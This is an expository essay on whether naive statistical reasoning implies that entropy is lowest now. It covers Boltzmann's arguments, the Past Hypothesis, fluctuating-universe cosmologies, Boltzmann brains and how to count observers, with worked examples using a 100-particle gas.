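# Is entropy at its lowest now? Which observers can trust their reasoning about the universe's past

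## Entropy and the argument that it is lowest now

Entropy measures, roughly, how disordered a body is. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Ice melts in hot coffee, gas from a leaking canister fills the room, and nobody sees either process happen in reverse. Physicists and philosophers call this lasting, one-way increase in entropy the arrow of time. The laws that govern single particles have no such direction. Chen (2020) points out in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* that if a sequence of particle positions obeys Newton's laws, the same sequence in reverse does too, and that the basic equations of quantum mechanics and general relativity are symmetric in much the same way.

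In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained statistically why entropy increases: a system with low entropy has vastly more ways of moving to higher entropy than to lower. Because the laws of physics are symmetric in time, the same reasoning implies that entropy was also higher in the past. Someone who knows only the present state of the universe and reasons as Boltzmann did should therefore believe that entropy is at its lowest now. Almost nobody believes this. In a universe with a real arrow of time, people who reasoned this way would be wrong at almost every date, though there may be other universes in which they would be right. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions.

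### Microstates, macrostates and volume

The microstate of a gas in a closed box is the complete list of every particle's position and momentum. No one could write this list down for a real gas, and for most purposes no one needs it. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as the size or temperature of the gas. In *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior*, Lebowitz (2021) specifies a macrostate by dividing the box into many cells, though far fewer than there are particles, and recording the number of particles in each cell, their momentum and their energy, all within some tolerance. An enormous number of microstates fit any one such description.

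Each point in phase space is one possible microstate. Describing a particle takes three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the phase space of N particles has 6N dimensions. A macrostate occupies a whole region of this space. As the gas evolves, its point moves from region to region along a path that the laws of motion fix completely, both forward and backward in time.

Physicists compare the sizes of regions by volume, because each region contains infinitely many points. The volume they use, called the phase-space measure or Liouville measure, stays the same as the points in a region follow the laws of motion. After an hour, the region may have become a tangle of thin threads, but its volume is unchanged. This is the main reason for preferring this measure to others. If the measure changed over time, the same set of histories could make up most of the possibilities today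 and only a few of them tomorrow.

Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of a volume. If the current macrostate occupies a region of volume |Γ|, then

S = k log |Γ|,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The logarithm makes entropies add up: the phase-space volumes of two separate bodies multiply, so their entropies sum, as thermodynamics requires.

The volumes differ enormously. Lebowitz compares a gas that sits entirely in the left half of its box with one that is split almost evenly between the halves. The ratio of the two volumes is about 2⁻ᴺ, which for 100 particles is less than one in 10³⁰. One macrostate, thermal equilibrium, usually takes up nearly all the volume available at a given energy. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) puts the share of all the other macrostates together at about 10 to the power −cN, where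 c is a positive constant. The definition of entropy depends partly on human choices, since different physicists may pick different cells and tolerances. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows.

A property is typical if it is true of all but a tiny share of the possibilities, as counted by a stated measure. Goldstein and colleagues use the digits of π as an example. π is not random, and it cannot be generated again to get a different number. But its digits presumably look random in the way that the digits of most numbers between 3 and 4 do, so π is typical in that respect. Unlike ordinary probability, typicality does not need repeated trials, which makes it a natural notion to apply to the universe, since we can observe only one.

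### Why most microstates head for higher entropy

If every microstate in a macrostate M with less than the maximum entropy evolves for a time t, the resulting microstates fill a region of the same volume as M. The macrostates with lower entropy than M have far less volume combined than M alone. Goldstein and colleagues offer this as a rule of thumb, with exceptions where a symmetry gives two macrostates the same size. Only a tiny minority of the evolved microstates can fit into that smaller volume, so for nearly all of them, entropy at time t is no lower than it was at the start.

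This much follows from sizes alone. For entropy to actually rise, and at a reasonable speed, also requires that the motion not be specially arranged to keep the points where they are. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that a dilute gas of hard spheres, started from almost any microstate of a given macrostate, follows Boltzmann's equation, under which entropy increases. His proof covered only about a fifth of the average time between collisions. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, report that Deng, Hani and Ma extended the derivation to long times in 2024, but that the newer result concerns an average over microstates and does not establish which individual gases obey the equation.

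The mathematics is easier for a gas whose particles never collide, and De Bièvre and Parris (2017), in *A rigourous demonstration of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario*, calculated how unlikely such a gas is to depart from equilibrium once it has settled. In their example, a membrane holding the gas in one half of a one-cubic-centimetre cell bursts, at ordinary pressure and temperature. After a short time, the chance that the pressure in a given cubic millimetre differs from its equilibrium value by more than five parts per million is below 10⁻⁶⁵⁰. If someone measured that pressure every femtosecond for three billion years, the chance of seeing even one such deviation would still be below 10⁻⁶¹⁷.

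Boltzmann's colleague Josef Loschmidt saw early on that entropy cannot increase from every microstate. Suppose a gas spreads out and all its velocities are then reversed at once. The laws of physics allow this reversed microstate, and from it the gas will shrink back to where it started. Boltzmann answered in 1877 that such microstates exist but are extraordinarily rare. His wording baffled many later readers, but according to *Boltzmann's reply to the Loschmidt paradox*, a translation with commentary, his answer contains the essentials of a correct account.

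### The same count for the past

The argument from volumes applies equally in both directions of time. The laws preserve volume whether one follows them forwards or backwards, and the low-entropy regions are just as small an hour ago as an hour from now. So only a tiny minority of the microstates in M can have come from lower entropy. Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2016), in *Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe*, list it as a standard fact of statistical mechanics that for most microstates in a macrostate below maximum entropy, entropy increases in both directions of time away from the moment in question. Rigorous theorems also support this, since Lanford's theorem holds for earlier times as well as later ones, and the estimate on which De Bièvre and Parris build their proof takes the same form for negative times as for positive.

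*Boltzmann and Gibbs*, a paper on the two founders' notions of entropy, sorts the microstates of M by what came before and what comes after. Nearly all the volume belongs to microstates with higher entropy both before and after, for which entropy is at a minimum now. A tiny fraction belongs to microstates that came from lower entropy and go on to higher, which is the kind of history that people take the real universe to have. Reversing every velocity turns each of these into a microstate that came from higher entropy and goes on to lower. If M looks the same after the reversal, as Lazarovici and Reichert (2020) assume for simplicity in *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis*, the two kinds have exactly equal volume. Judged by volume alone, then, a history that has obeyed the second law up to now is no more common than one that is about to violate it drastically.

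### Naive evidential reasoning

These facts about volumes become a claim about the world only when someone uses them to form beliefs. The most direct way of doing so has three steps:

1. Observe the present macrostate.
2. Spread probability evenly, by volume, over all the microstates that fit it.
3. Run the laws of motion from those microstates into the future and into the past, and believe whatever happens in nearly all of them.

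Lazarovici and Reichert call this naive evidential reasoning, a name they took from an unpublished 2011 draft of the paper by Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì. The published version describes the same procedure. Each step looks reasonable. An observer sees only the macrostate, the observation gives no reason to prefer one microstate that fits it over another, and the laws, so far as anyone knows, work equally well in both directions of time.

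The method successfully predicts what gases, liquids and solids will do next, which is much of the practical use of statistical mechanics, but it fails badly when applied to the past. It implies that a half-melted ice cube in a glass was more melted ten minutes ago and has been freezing on its own since. In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci points out that the method also implies that there was never an ice age, that the fossils in museums did not come from living dinosaurs, and that the microwave radiation filling the sky is not a relic of the big bang. The apparent evidence of this past would consist of chance arrangements that formed out of greater disorder and happen to look like records.

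The method also contradicts itself when the same person uses it at two different times. Suppose an observer applies it to a cooling cup of coffee at noon and again at one o'clock. The noon calculation gives higher entropy at one than at noon, and the one o'clock calculation gives the reverse. Goldstein and colleagues explain why in the 2019 paper. If the probability is spread evenly over the noon macrostate, then an hour later the laws will have carried it to a region that does not coincide with any macrostate, so it cannot also be even over the one o'clock macrostate. A person can therefore assume an even spread at only one moment of a history, and has to say which. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) makes the related point that Boltzmann's theorem gives an increase in both directions of time from whatever moment entropy is known to have had a particular low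 value. Someone who applies it to the present moment will therefore get the minimum at the present moment.

### A gas in three quarters of a box

A small example shows how the method can be so good at predicting the future and so bad at inferring the past. A box holds 100 particles that exert no forces on one another. All of them are now in the left three quarters of the box, with no wall to keep them there. Someone released them from the left half a short while ago by pulling out a partition, but the observer knows only the present macrostate.

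The particles' energy does not depend on where they are, so the volumes can be compared using positions alone. The microstates with every particle in the left half make up (1/2)¹⁰⁰ of the total volume, and those with every particle in the left three quarters make up (3/4)¹⁰⁰. In units of k, the gas in three quarters of the box has about 41 more entropy than the gas in half of it, and about 29 less than the gas in the whole box.

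Now pick an earlier time, say one second ago, and ask how many of the microstates that fit the present macrostate were in the left half then. The microstates that were in the left half one second ago occupied a volume of (1/2)¹⁰⁰. The laws conserve volume, so today they still occupy (1/2)¹⁰⁰, wherever in phase space they have got to. Even if every one of them now lies within the present macrostate, their share of it is at most

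(1/2)¹⁰⁰ / (3/4)¹⁰⁰ = (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

An observer who follows the three steps will therefore bet at odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one that the gas was not in the left half one second ago, and will lose. Even if we choose a billion earlier moments, the share of microstates that were in the left half at even one of them is no more than 2.5 in a billion. If the box held 3 × 10¹⁹ particles, as a cubic centimetre of ordinary air does, instead of 100, the share for one moment would have about five billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The observer will believe that the gas earlier filled the whole box and has since contracted on its own into three quarters of it.

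The same observer predicts the future accurately. Once the particles have had time to cross the box repeatedly, each has about a three-in-four chance of being in the left three quarters at any given moment, independently of the others. So in all but about (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or three in ten trillion, of the microstates that fit the observation, at least one particle will be in the quarter that is now empty. In nearly all of them, the particles will be spread roughly evenly across the box. The real gas also spreads out this way, although its microstate belongs to the tiny fraction that came from the left half.

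The microstate is untypical because its positions and velocities are coordinated so that all hundred particles, traced back along their paths, arrive in the left half at the same moment. Nothing comparable happens when the particles are followed forward, so the microstate's future is ordinary. Lebowitz describes the general case, in which microstates that have come from a smaller region behave like typical members of the larger region going forward, but very untypically going backward. For gases with collisions, Goldstein and colleagues call the corresponding claim a conjecture, which in 2019 had been proved only for the short time that Lanford's theorem covers. They find it plausible because the special correlations in such a gas should concern collisions that have already happened, leaving future collisions as disorderly as in any other gas.

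### The Past Hypothesis

The observer of the box would have got the past right by taking account of the partition, and the standard repair for the universe works in the same way. The Past Hypothesis is the postulate that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named it in 2000, though Boltzmann had already considered the idea in the 1890s. Chen pairs it with what he calls the Statistical Postulate, which spreads probability evenly over the microstates of that first macrostate. Moving the even spread from the present to the beginning rules out every microstate that did not come from the low-entropy start, however well it fits what people now observe. The reasoning then implies that fossils came from dinosaurs, and Boltzmann's reasoning about the future stays the same. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes the common view that the probabilities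 and the laws remain symmetric in time and the whole asymmetry comes from this one added condition. The condition is strong, since the mathematician Roger Penrose estimated that the initial macrostate takes up one part in 10 to the power 10¹²³ of the available phase space. Whether anything can justify belief in it is disputed.

The hypothesis of a low-entropy beginning does not imply that entropy has risen steadily since then, even when combined with the present macrostate. *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026) notes that in simple models, where a system jumps at random between macrostates, the expected entropy can rise above its final value and then fall to it. A steady rise seems to need the further assumption that too little time has passed for this to happen.

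### Three questions for any universe

In the box, the story about the partition settled that the method had failed. Had the gas got into the left three quarters by a rare accident, after ages of undisturbed equilibrium, the same verdict about its past would very probably have been correct. The reliability of naive evidential reasoning thus depends on the kind of history its user lives in. Lazarovici and Reichert complain that discussions of the subject often run together two things, what the laws make typical and what an observer may infer from the present, and they argue that one has to settle the typical history before judging the inference. With a count of successes and failures added, this gives three questions to put to a model universe:

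1. What entropy curve does a typical history have?
2. What does an observer conclude there by naive evidential reasoning?
3. For what share of observers, or of times, is that conclusion right?

The answer to the second question is nearly always that entropy is lowest now, and it matters how this compares with the answers to the other two. Two moments in one history cannot both have the lowest entropy. So if entropy rises for billions of years from a single low point, the method must give the wrong answer to nearly everyone who lives during the rise. But an eternal universe that fluctuates around equilibrium has many low points, and most moments that look like the present may be among them. If phase space has infinite volume, as it does for a gas with no box around it, "nearly all the microstates" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which finite part of phase space to count.

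## An eternal universe that fluctuates around equilibrium

Suppose that the universe has existed forever and that its entropy has a maximum. A gas in a permanently isolated box is a small model of such a universe. According to Lazarovici and Reichert, the gas is typically in equilibrium for almost all of its history, but every so often it fluctuates by chance into a state of low entropy and then returns to equilibrium. While its entropy is rising, there is an arrow of time. In the 1890s Boltzmann suggested that the ordered world around us is one of these low-entropy fluctuations.

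### Boltzmann's reply to Zermelo

Boltzmann published the idea in 1895, at the end of an article answering critics of his theory of gases, and used it again the next year against the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In 1890, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had proved that a mechanical system whose phase space has finite volume will, from almost any starting point, eventually return as close as one likes to where it began. He remarked that anyone who wanted to see heat pass from a cold body to a warm one would need only "a little patience". Zermelo objected that a quantity that keeps returning to its old values cannot always increase, so mechanics cannot explain the second law. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts that Boltzmann offered several replies, not all consistent with one another. In one, he accepted that systems return and appealed to the cosmology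 he had published the year before.

Boltzmann credited this cosmology to his former assistant, a Dr. Schuetz. In it, the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and "therefore dead", but here and there a region the size of our galaxy departs from equilibrium for some eons, and its entropy dips. Time has no overall direction in this universe. Living beings inside a dip call the direction of lower entropy the past, much as people everywhere on Earth call the direction of its centre down. Beings on the two sides of the same dip therefore call opposite directions of time the past, and both find that entropy increases.

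Boltzmann knew that a region as orderly as ours would be extremely rare. Milan Ćirković's *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle* reproduces his 1895 answer that even a very improbable state is likely to occur somewhere in a large enough universe. It is also not strange that we live in such a region, since nothing can live in equilibrium. Carroll says this is arguably the first scientific use of the anthropic principle, which holds that observers can find themselves only where conditions allow them to exist.

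### How much rarer a deeper dip is

The depth of a dip is the difference between the maximum entropy and the entropy at the bottom. Its frequency is the number of dips of about that depth in a very long stretch of time, divided by the length of the stretch. The frequency is roughly proportional to

exp(−depth/k).

The formula follows from the definition of entropy. A macrostate with entropy ΔS below the maximum has exp(−ΔS/k) times the phase-space volume of equilibrium. If the motion is ergodic, then over a long time the system spends a share of its time in each region of phase space proportional to the region's volume, so low-entropy macrostates take up correspondingly little of its history. But Goldstein and colleagues note that under ergodic motion, a dip in entropy deep enough to produce a world like ours would occur again and again, from all but a negligible set of starting points.

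If the box of 100 particles now has no partition and is left undisturbed, each particle spends, over a long time, half its time in the left half of the box and three quarters of its time in the left three quarters. All 100 are therefore in the left three quarters for about 3 parts in 10¹³ of the time, and in the left half for about 8 parts in 10³¹. If a particle takes about a millisecond to cross the box, the gas will gather in the left three quarters about once every year and a half, for about 15 millionths of a second. It will gather in the left half about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ years, roughly thirty million times the age of the universe. Yet the entropy falls only about 41k lower when the gas gathers in the left half than when it gathers in the left three quarters.

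Entropy differences in the real universe are far greater. *The Arrow of Time*, a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe, gives the entropy of the early observable universe as 10⁸⁸ or less and today's as 10¹⁰¹ or more, in units of k. The difference is practically 10¹⁰¹, so a dip that reaches the early state is rarer than one that stops at the present state by a factor of about exp(10¹⁰¹), a number with some 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

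### Most observers are near the bottom

A moment in this endless history at which entropy has some given low value lies either near the bottom of a dip of about that depth or on the side of a deeper one. Boltzmann concluded in 1895 that the first case is far more probable, because deeper dips are so rare. From most such moments, entropy rises toward both the past and the future. An observer who uses naive evidential reasoning reaches the same conclusion, and so is usually right.

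The agreement arises because naive evidential reasoning weighs microstates by volume, and in an ergodic universe with infinite time, volume also determines how often each kind of microstate occurs. Take the box again, with the same numbers as before. Moments that come one second after the gas was in the left half cannot be more common than moments when it is in the left half. So, of all the moments when the gas fills the left three quarters, at most a fraction (2/3)¹⁰⁰ came one second after a moment when it was in the left half. An observer who bets at odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to one that the gas was not in the left half one second ago therefore wins almost every time in the undisturbed box, although the same bet lost when someone had pulled out a partition.

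We can make "near the bottom" fairly exact. Of the dips that reach a given entropy, a fraction of roughly exp(−d/k) fall at least d further. Fewer than one in a hundred fall another 5k. A gram of ice gains about 9 × 10²² k in entropy when it melts, so if someone in this universe sees a half-melted ice cube and remembers it whole, the memory is almost certainly false.

Deep dips hold more observers than shallow ones, but not enough to make up for their rarity. A dip that produces a universe of galaxies could support life for billions of years, while a shallow one may contain a single observer for a moment. Even with a generous allowance for simulated minds, Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers in a universe like ours at no more than 10¹²⁴. Multiplying by 10¹²⁴ makes no noticeable difference to a factor of exp(10¹⁰¹).

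### Eddington's mathematical physicists

Boltzmann published his comparison of the two cases in the same article as Schuetz's idea, but he does not seem to have noticed how badly they fit together. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington noticed this in 1931. He began with the crude objection that almost every date in an eternal universe falls within equilibrium and ours does not. He thought this objection unfair, because nobody could raise it in equilibrium. Defenders of the idea may therefore exclude every date at which the universe contains nobody capable of speculating about it.

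Excluding those dates is not enough, because shallow dips still vastly outnumber deep ones among the dates that remain. A universe that contains mathematical physicists should therefore, on any date one picks, show the "maximum disorganization" that still allows them to exist. Ours is far more organised than that, since mathematical physicists may need a sun and a planet but don't obviously need billions of other galaxies. Eddington concluded that something besides chance must have shaped the universe, and that it was best to place it at the beginning of time.

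### Feynman's bones and books

The American physicist Richard Feynman turned the argument into a test that anyone can repeat. In *The Character of Physical Law*, he compares the physicist, who predicts what will happen next, with the geologist and the historian. A geologist who finds certain bones predicts that further digging will turn up similar ones. A historian who dates the French Revolution to 1789 is in effect predicting that the next book about it will give the same date. These predictions keep succeeding, and Feynman asked how that is possible if the world is a chance dip in entropy.

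Feynman called the fluctuation theory "ridiculous" in his *Lectures on Physics* and explained the difficulty with a box of black and white molecules. Suppose someone looks at one part of the box and finds the two colours neatly separated. If this order arose by chance from a complete mixture, the most likely explanation is the smallest dip in entropy that would produce it, in which the rest of the box is still mixed. In Feynman's words, "we would not expect order anywhere but where we have just noticed it". Under the fluctuation theory, then, the next bone we find should not match earlier ones, the next book we open should not mention Napoleon, and an unexplored part of the sky should not contain hot stars in cold space.

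Suppose the piece under observation holds 50 molecules, all on their proper side, and an unseen piece holds 50 more. Each extra molecule that has to be on its proper side makes the dip about 0.7k deeper and half as frequent, so order in both pieces is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times rarer than order in the first piece alone. On the theory that the whole box began in order, we expect the second piece to be ordered too. Finding it ordered would shift the odds towards that theory by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and each further ordered piece would shift them again.

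Readers of Preposterous Universe's *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains* objected that a single universe cannot refute a theory of probabilities, since unlikely things do happen. Carroll replied that the argument doesn't depend on how unlikely we are, because it takes as given our existence and anything else we think we know. The theory then makes a definite prediction that we should see equilibrium wherever we have not yet looked, and that prediction is wrong every time we look.

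The odds shift only if a rival theory starts out with some credibility. If the only candidates were dips of various depths, we would conclude from another matching bone only that the dip was a little deeper than we had thought. We could apply naive evidential reasoning afresh after every discovery, and each time we would conclude that entropy was lowest now and that the next discovery would be a mess. No single present state can refute this reasoning, but the run of failed predictions counts against it, provided that we trust our records of having made them.

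Feynman's objection therefore doesn't change the earlier result about reliability. In a fluctuating universe, someone who finds a fossil and denies that it came from a dinosaur is almost always right. The objection is about whether we live in such a universe. Predictions that would almost always succeed there keep failing here, which is evidence that we don't.

### Boltzmann brains

If the smallest sufficient dip in entropy is always the most likely, there is no reason to expect a sun and a planet. The cosmologists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo concluded that most observers in a fluctuating universe should be something like a lone brain surrounded by equilibrium, since an observer needs only the parts that thinking requires. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. Carroll defines it as a configuration of matter that, together with its local environment, is as close as possible to equilibrium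 while still qualifying as an intelligent observer. Tumulka (2018), in *The Problem of Boltzmann Brains and How Bohmian Mechanics Helps Solve It*, starts instead from the present macrostate of your brain. He observes that in a gas at equilibrium, given enough time, some atoms are certain to come together by coincidence in a microstate that belongs to that macrostate.

Carroll estimates how often a brain would form by chance in the thin, cold radiation that may fill the far future of our universe. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. Making it would use up the energy of about 10⁶⁶ particles of the radiation, and removing each particle lowers the entropy by roughly k, so the brain's frequency is about exp(−10⁶⁶). A chance copy of today's universe would be far rarer, because its entropy is only around 10¹⁰¹ k, while the maximum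 in the same setting is about 10¹²² k. There would be about exp(10¹²²) brains for every such copy.

A Boltzmann brain usually forms gradually rather than popping into existence, as Anthony Aguirre, Carroll and Matthew Johnson describe in *Out of equilibrium* (2011). Over eons, matter assembles into a brain, which at first runs in a way that lowers entropy. The brain reaches the specified configuration, thinks normally for a short time, and then dies and dissolves. The assembly looks like decay played backwards, as one would expect in a dip in entropy.

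Carroll argues that how often a fluctuation occurs depends on its entropy, not on its complexity, so a brain should appear by chance far more often than an ordered universe even if the two are equally complex. He was answering the science writer George Musser, who objected that a brain that believes it sees an ordered universe contains a model of that universe and should therefore be just as complex. The description "all the white gas on one side, all the black gas on the other" is equally short for a small box and a large one, but reaching that arrangement by chance takes a far greater drop in entropy in the large box.

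Tumulka takes our experience as evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains, because most of them find themselves in the midst of equilibrium and we do not. This argument is weaker against the Boltzmann brains that happen to have all of our memories and perceptions, which would also greatly outnumber ordinary people with the same memories and perceptions. In *What if Time Really Exists?* (2008), Carroll had already concluded that, whatever a given observer has seen, recorded and remembered, everything else in the universe is overwhelmingly likely to be in equilibrium. He argues that this is the real problem, because a theory with this consequence undermines the evidence anyone could have for believing the theory.

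### An improbable beginning

We can still keep the fluctuating universe if we assume that we live on the rising side of an exceptionally deep dip in entropy. Lazarovici and Reichert regard this assumption as the only way out and point out that it amounts to a form of the Past Hypothesis. It is a self-locating belief, since it concerns where we are in history and leaves the history itself unchanged. But it gives up the main attraction of Schuetz's idea, which was to explain an ordered world by chance and unlimited time alone.

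Feynman preferred to add to the laws of physics the hypothesis that the universe was more ordered in the past. Boltzmann had considered much the same idea in answering Zermelo. His "assumption A" was that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, started from a very improbable state and is still in one. He granted that this was "of course unprovable", but in an 1897 passage that Lazarovici and Reichert quote, he called it reasonable because it explains the facts of experience and nobody should expect to deduce it from anything more fundamental. The proposal was bolder then than it may look now because, as Carroll observes, Boltzmann was writing well before general relativity and the big bang, when Newtonian mechanics gave no reason to think that the universe had started at all.

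## A universe with a low-entropy beginning and an endless future

Boltzmann's unprovable "assumption A", that the universe began with very low entropy, is now the standard picture. The universe began about 13.8 billion years ago, and its entropy has risen since and will keep rising until it reaches a maximum. If the cosmological model that best fits the data is right, time then continues without end. Lazarovici and Reichert explain that this picture needs the low-entropy beginning because 13.8 billion years is far too short for a universe at maximum entropy to produce a large fluctuation. Without that beginning, a typical history of that length would have no arrow of time.

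### How the Past Hypothesis changes the inference

Someone who accepts the Past Hypothesis spreads probability evenly over the universe's low-entropy initial macrostate instead of its present one. Present evidence still rules out every history that does not lead to what people now observe, but all the histories under consideration start in that initial macrostate.

We can calculate how much this procedure throws away, in the same way as for the gas in three quarters of a box. If the initial macrostate has volume |Γ₀|, the microstates that came from it make up a share of the present macrostate of at most

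|Γ₀| / |Γ_now| = exp(−(S_now − S_start)/k).

Entropy was at most 10⁸⁸ k at the start and is at least 10¹⁰¹ k now, so the share of present microstates compatible with the Past Hypothesis is about exp(−10¹⁰¹). The hypothesis therefore excludes practically all of the microstates that the naive method relied on. In almost all of those that remain, entropy has risen over the last 13.8 billion years. A fossil could still have formed by chance, without a dinosaur, but only through a large local drop in entropy, which occurs in very few of the remaining histories.

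The procedure also requires specifying how long to run the laws. Astronomers infer the age of the universe from galaxies and radiation that they observe now, and these observations are part of the present macrostate. If the same macrostate also occurs at other dates, the Past Hypothesis does not determine which of those dates is ours.

### Copies of the evidence after equilibrium

In a universe with a maximum entropy and endless time, the same macrostate does occur at other dates, because once the universe reaches equilibrium, it behaves like the eternal fluctuating universe that Boltzmann described. The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2012), in *Bumps on the Road to Here (from Eternity)*, concludes that the standard picture therefore leads back to Boltzmann brains. His example is the copy of Edward Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire on his desk. Over all of time, brains that arise by chance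 and seem to see this book vastly outnumber brains that see a book about a Roman Empire that really existed.

The Past Hypothesis, that the universe began with low entropy, is true for every observer in it, including a brain that forms by chance long after equilibrium. Such a brain is wrong about its recent past, which the hypothesis does not describe.

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had little reason to worry about brains forming by chance. Carroll explains that they expected the universe either to collapse, probably long before one could form, or to expand until no matter was left to make one. Then, in 1998, astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy density, in which case the universe approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands at a steady rate. A horizon surrounds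 every observer there. According to quantum theory, this horizon has a temperature, which Carroll estimates at about 10⁻²⁹ kelvin. It also has a finite entropy of about 10¹²² k. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind pointed out in 2002 that if this finite entropy limits the number of states available to the universe, a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies and fluctuations never stop.

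### Where the count stops

The share of observers who are early depends on how much time we count, as the box of 100 particles shows. Someone removes the partition that held the gas in the left half, and nobody touches the box again. The gas stays in the left three quarters for roughly the first quarter of a millisecond. After that it gathers there only by chance, as before, about once every year and a half, for some 15 millionths of a second each time.

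Suppose a camera takes pictures at random moments, and one picture shows the gas in the left three quarters. The chance that the picture dates from just after the release is about 96 percent if the camera runs for a year, about half if it runs for 25 years, and about 2 percent if it runs for a thousand years. Knowing all about the partition is little help to someone looking at the picture unless they also know how long the camera ran.

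The same calculation works for observers. Call those who evolved in the aftermath of the big bang ordinary, and those who formed by chance fluctuated. If a region of the universe produces N ordinary observers in all and R fluctuated ones per unit of time, then stopping the count at a time T gives

share of ordinary observers = N / (N + R × T).

For a region the size of the observable universe, Carroll's lower limit on N is the number of people who have ever lived, about 10¹¹, and his upper limit is the 10¹²⁴ already mentioned. He finds practically no fluctuated observers in a universe that lasts about as long as ours has so far, and about exp(10¹²²) in one that lasts long enough for recurrences. Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, put the changeover at a time of about exp(10⁶⁶).

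| Count stops after | Ordinary observers | Fluctuated observers | Naive evidential reasoning about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ seconds, about the present age | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | practically none | wrong for nearly everyone |
| about exp(10⁶⁶) seconds | the same | a comparable number | changes from mostly wrong to mostly right |
| about exp(10¹²²) seconds | the same | about exp(10¹²²) | right for nearly everyone |

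The uncertainty about N hardly affects when the changeover happens. The highest estimate is 10¹¹³ times the lowest, but this changes the exponent, 10⁶⁶, by only about 260. A stricter definition of an observer matters more. If a fluctuation must produce a whole planet with the mass of the Earth, Carroll's formula delays the changeover to roughly exp(3 × 10⁹³), but it would still happen in an endless future.

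As T grows without limit, the share of ordinary observers falls to zero. So even without a cut-off, the naive method is almost always right in an endless universe of this kind. Anyone who thinks it is wrong for us needs either a physical reason why the future ends soon enough or an extra assumption about where in time we are.

### Physical limits on the future

The universe may collapse. Measurements of galaxies and exploding stars suggest that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, may be weakening. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) puts the evidence for a change at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits a model in which the universe ends in a big crunch after 33 billion years. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) uses a different model and finds a 93.8 percent probability that expansion will eventually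 reverse, although in the best fit it never does. Empty space might also decay into a state of lower energy. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), whether this can happen in the Standard Model of particle physics depends on the exact mass of the top quark, and if it can, it should take much longer than the present age of the universe. Decay that slow may never reach all of space. It starts in bubbles, and Carroll argues that the space between them grows faster than they can fill it unless about one forms per observable region in each period comparable to the universe's age.

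Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack have also argued that in de Sitter space the quantum state may stop changing, in which case no fluctuated observers form. The argument fails if the universe has only finitely many states. For that case, Carroll and colleagues propose a universe that repeats exactly, returning to its low-entropy start before many fluctuated observers have formed. This requires every gap between its energy levels to be a whole multiple of one small unit. They say they have no idea why the levels would be spaced this way, or why the universe would start with such low entropy.

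### The Near Past Hypothesis

If none of these escapes works, we can add the missing assumption directly. Winsberg's Near Past Hypothesis is the self-locating belief that our present state lies between the universe's beginning and the time when it first relaxes to equilibrium. In the modern version, the interval ends when the universe first reaches de Sitter space.

The hypothesis is in effect a cut-off in time. Its exact position matters very little, because the universe contains practically no observers between the first equilibrium and about exp(10⁶⁶) seconds. Any cut-off in that period leaves the same observers on the early side.

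Winsberg doesn't think that observation could establish the hypothesis. He objects to Carroll's earlier claim that a universe full of fluctuated observers directly conflicts with observation. A Boltzmann brain can share all your memories, including those of experiments that came out as expected, so no data can rule out that you are one. Winsberg treats the Near Past Hypothesis as Albert treats the Past Hypothesis, as something we must assume to trust the records that physics relies on.

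Lazarovici and Reichert regard the assumption as part of the Past Hypothesis, "for what would be the point otherwise?" In their analysis, the Past Hypothesis does two things in a universe that began with the big bang. It explains why there is an arrow of time at all, since a typical young universe would have none, and it locates us on the first rise in entropy. The second, which they call its self-locating role, usually goes unnoticed because it is implicit in the statement that the universe is young. Saying that the universe is 13.8 billion years old means that *now* is 13.8 billion years after the beginning, which already places us before equilibrium.

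This role is also why they find it odd to call the Past Hypothesis a law of nature, as Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer do. They could accept a law about the initial state, but a fundamental law about where *we* are would surprise them.

### How to share credence among copies

Chen bases an argument on this oddity. He illustrates self-locating belief with an example by the philosopher John Perry, in which Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens finds a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, but however much he reads, he will not know where he is until he can say that *this* is aisle five on floor six. In the same way, we could know the complete history of the universe, including every fluctuation, without knowing which moment in it is ours.

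Chen assumes that fluctuations are possible, though he grants that this depends on whether the universe has a finite or an infinite range of states, which physicists have not settled. He also takes our evidence to be the present macrostate of the universe, including its galaxies, books and photographs, but not its past. He then considers how to divide credence, or degree of belief, among the moments that could be ours. The natural starting point is a principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Adam Elga defended a principle of this kind with the story of Dr. Evil, who learns in his moon base that someone on Earth has made a duplicate of him with exactly the same thoughts. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be unsure whether he is the duplicate.

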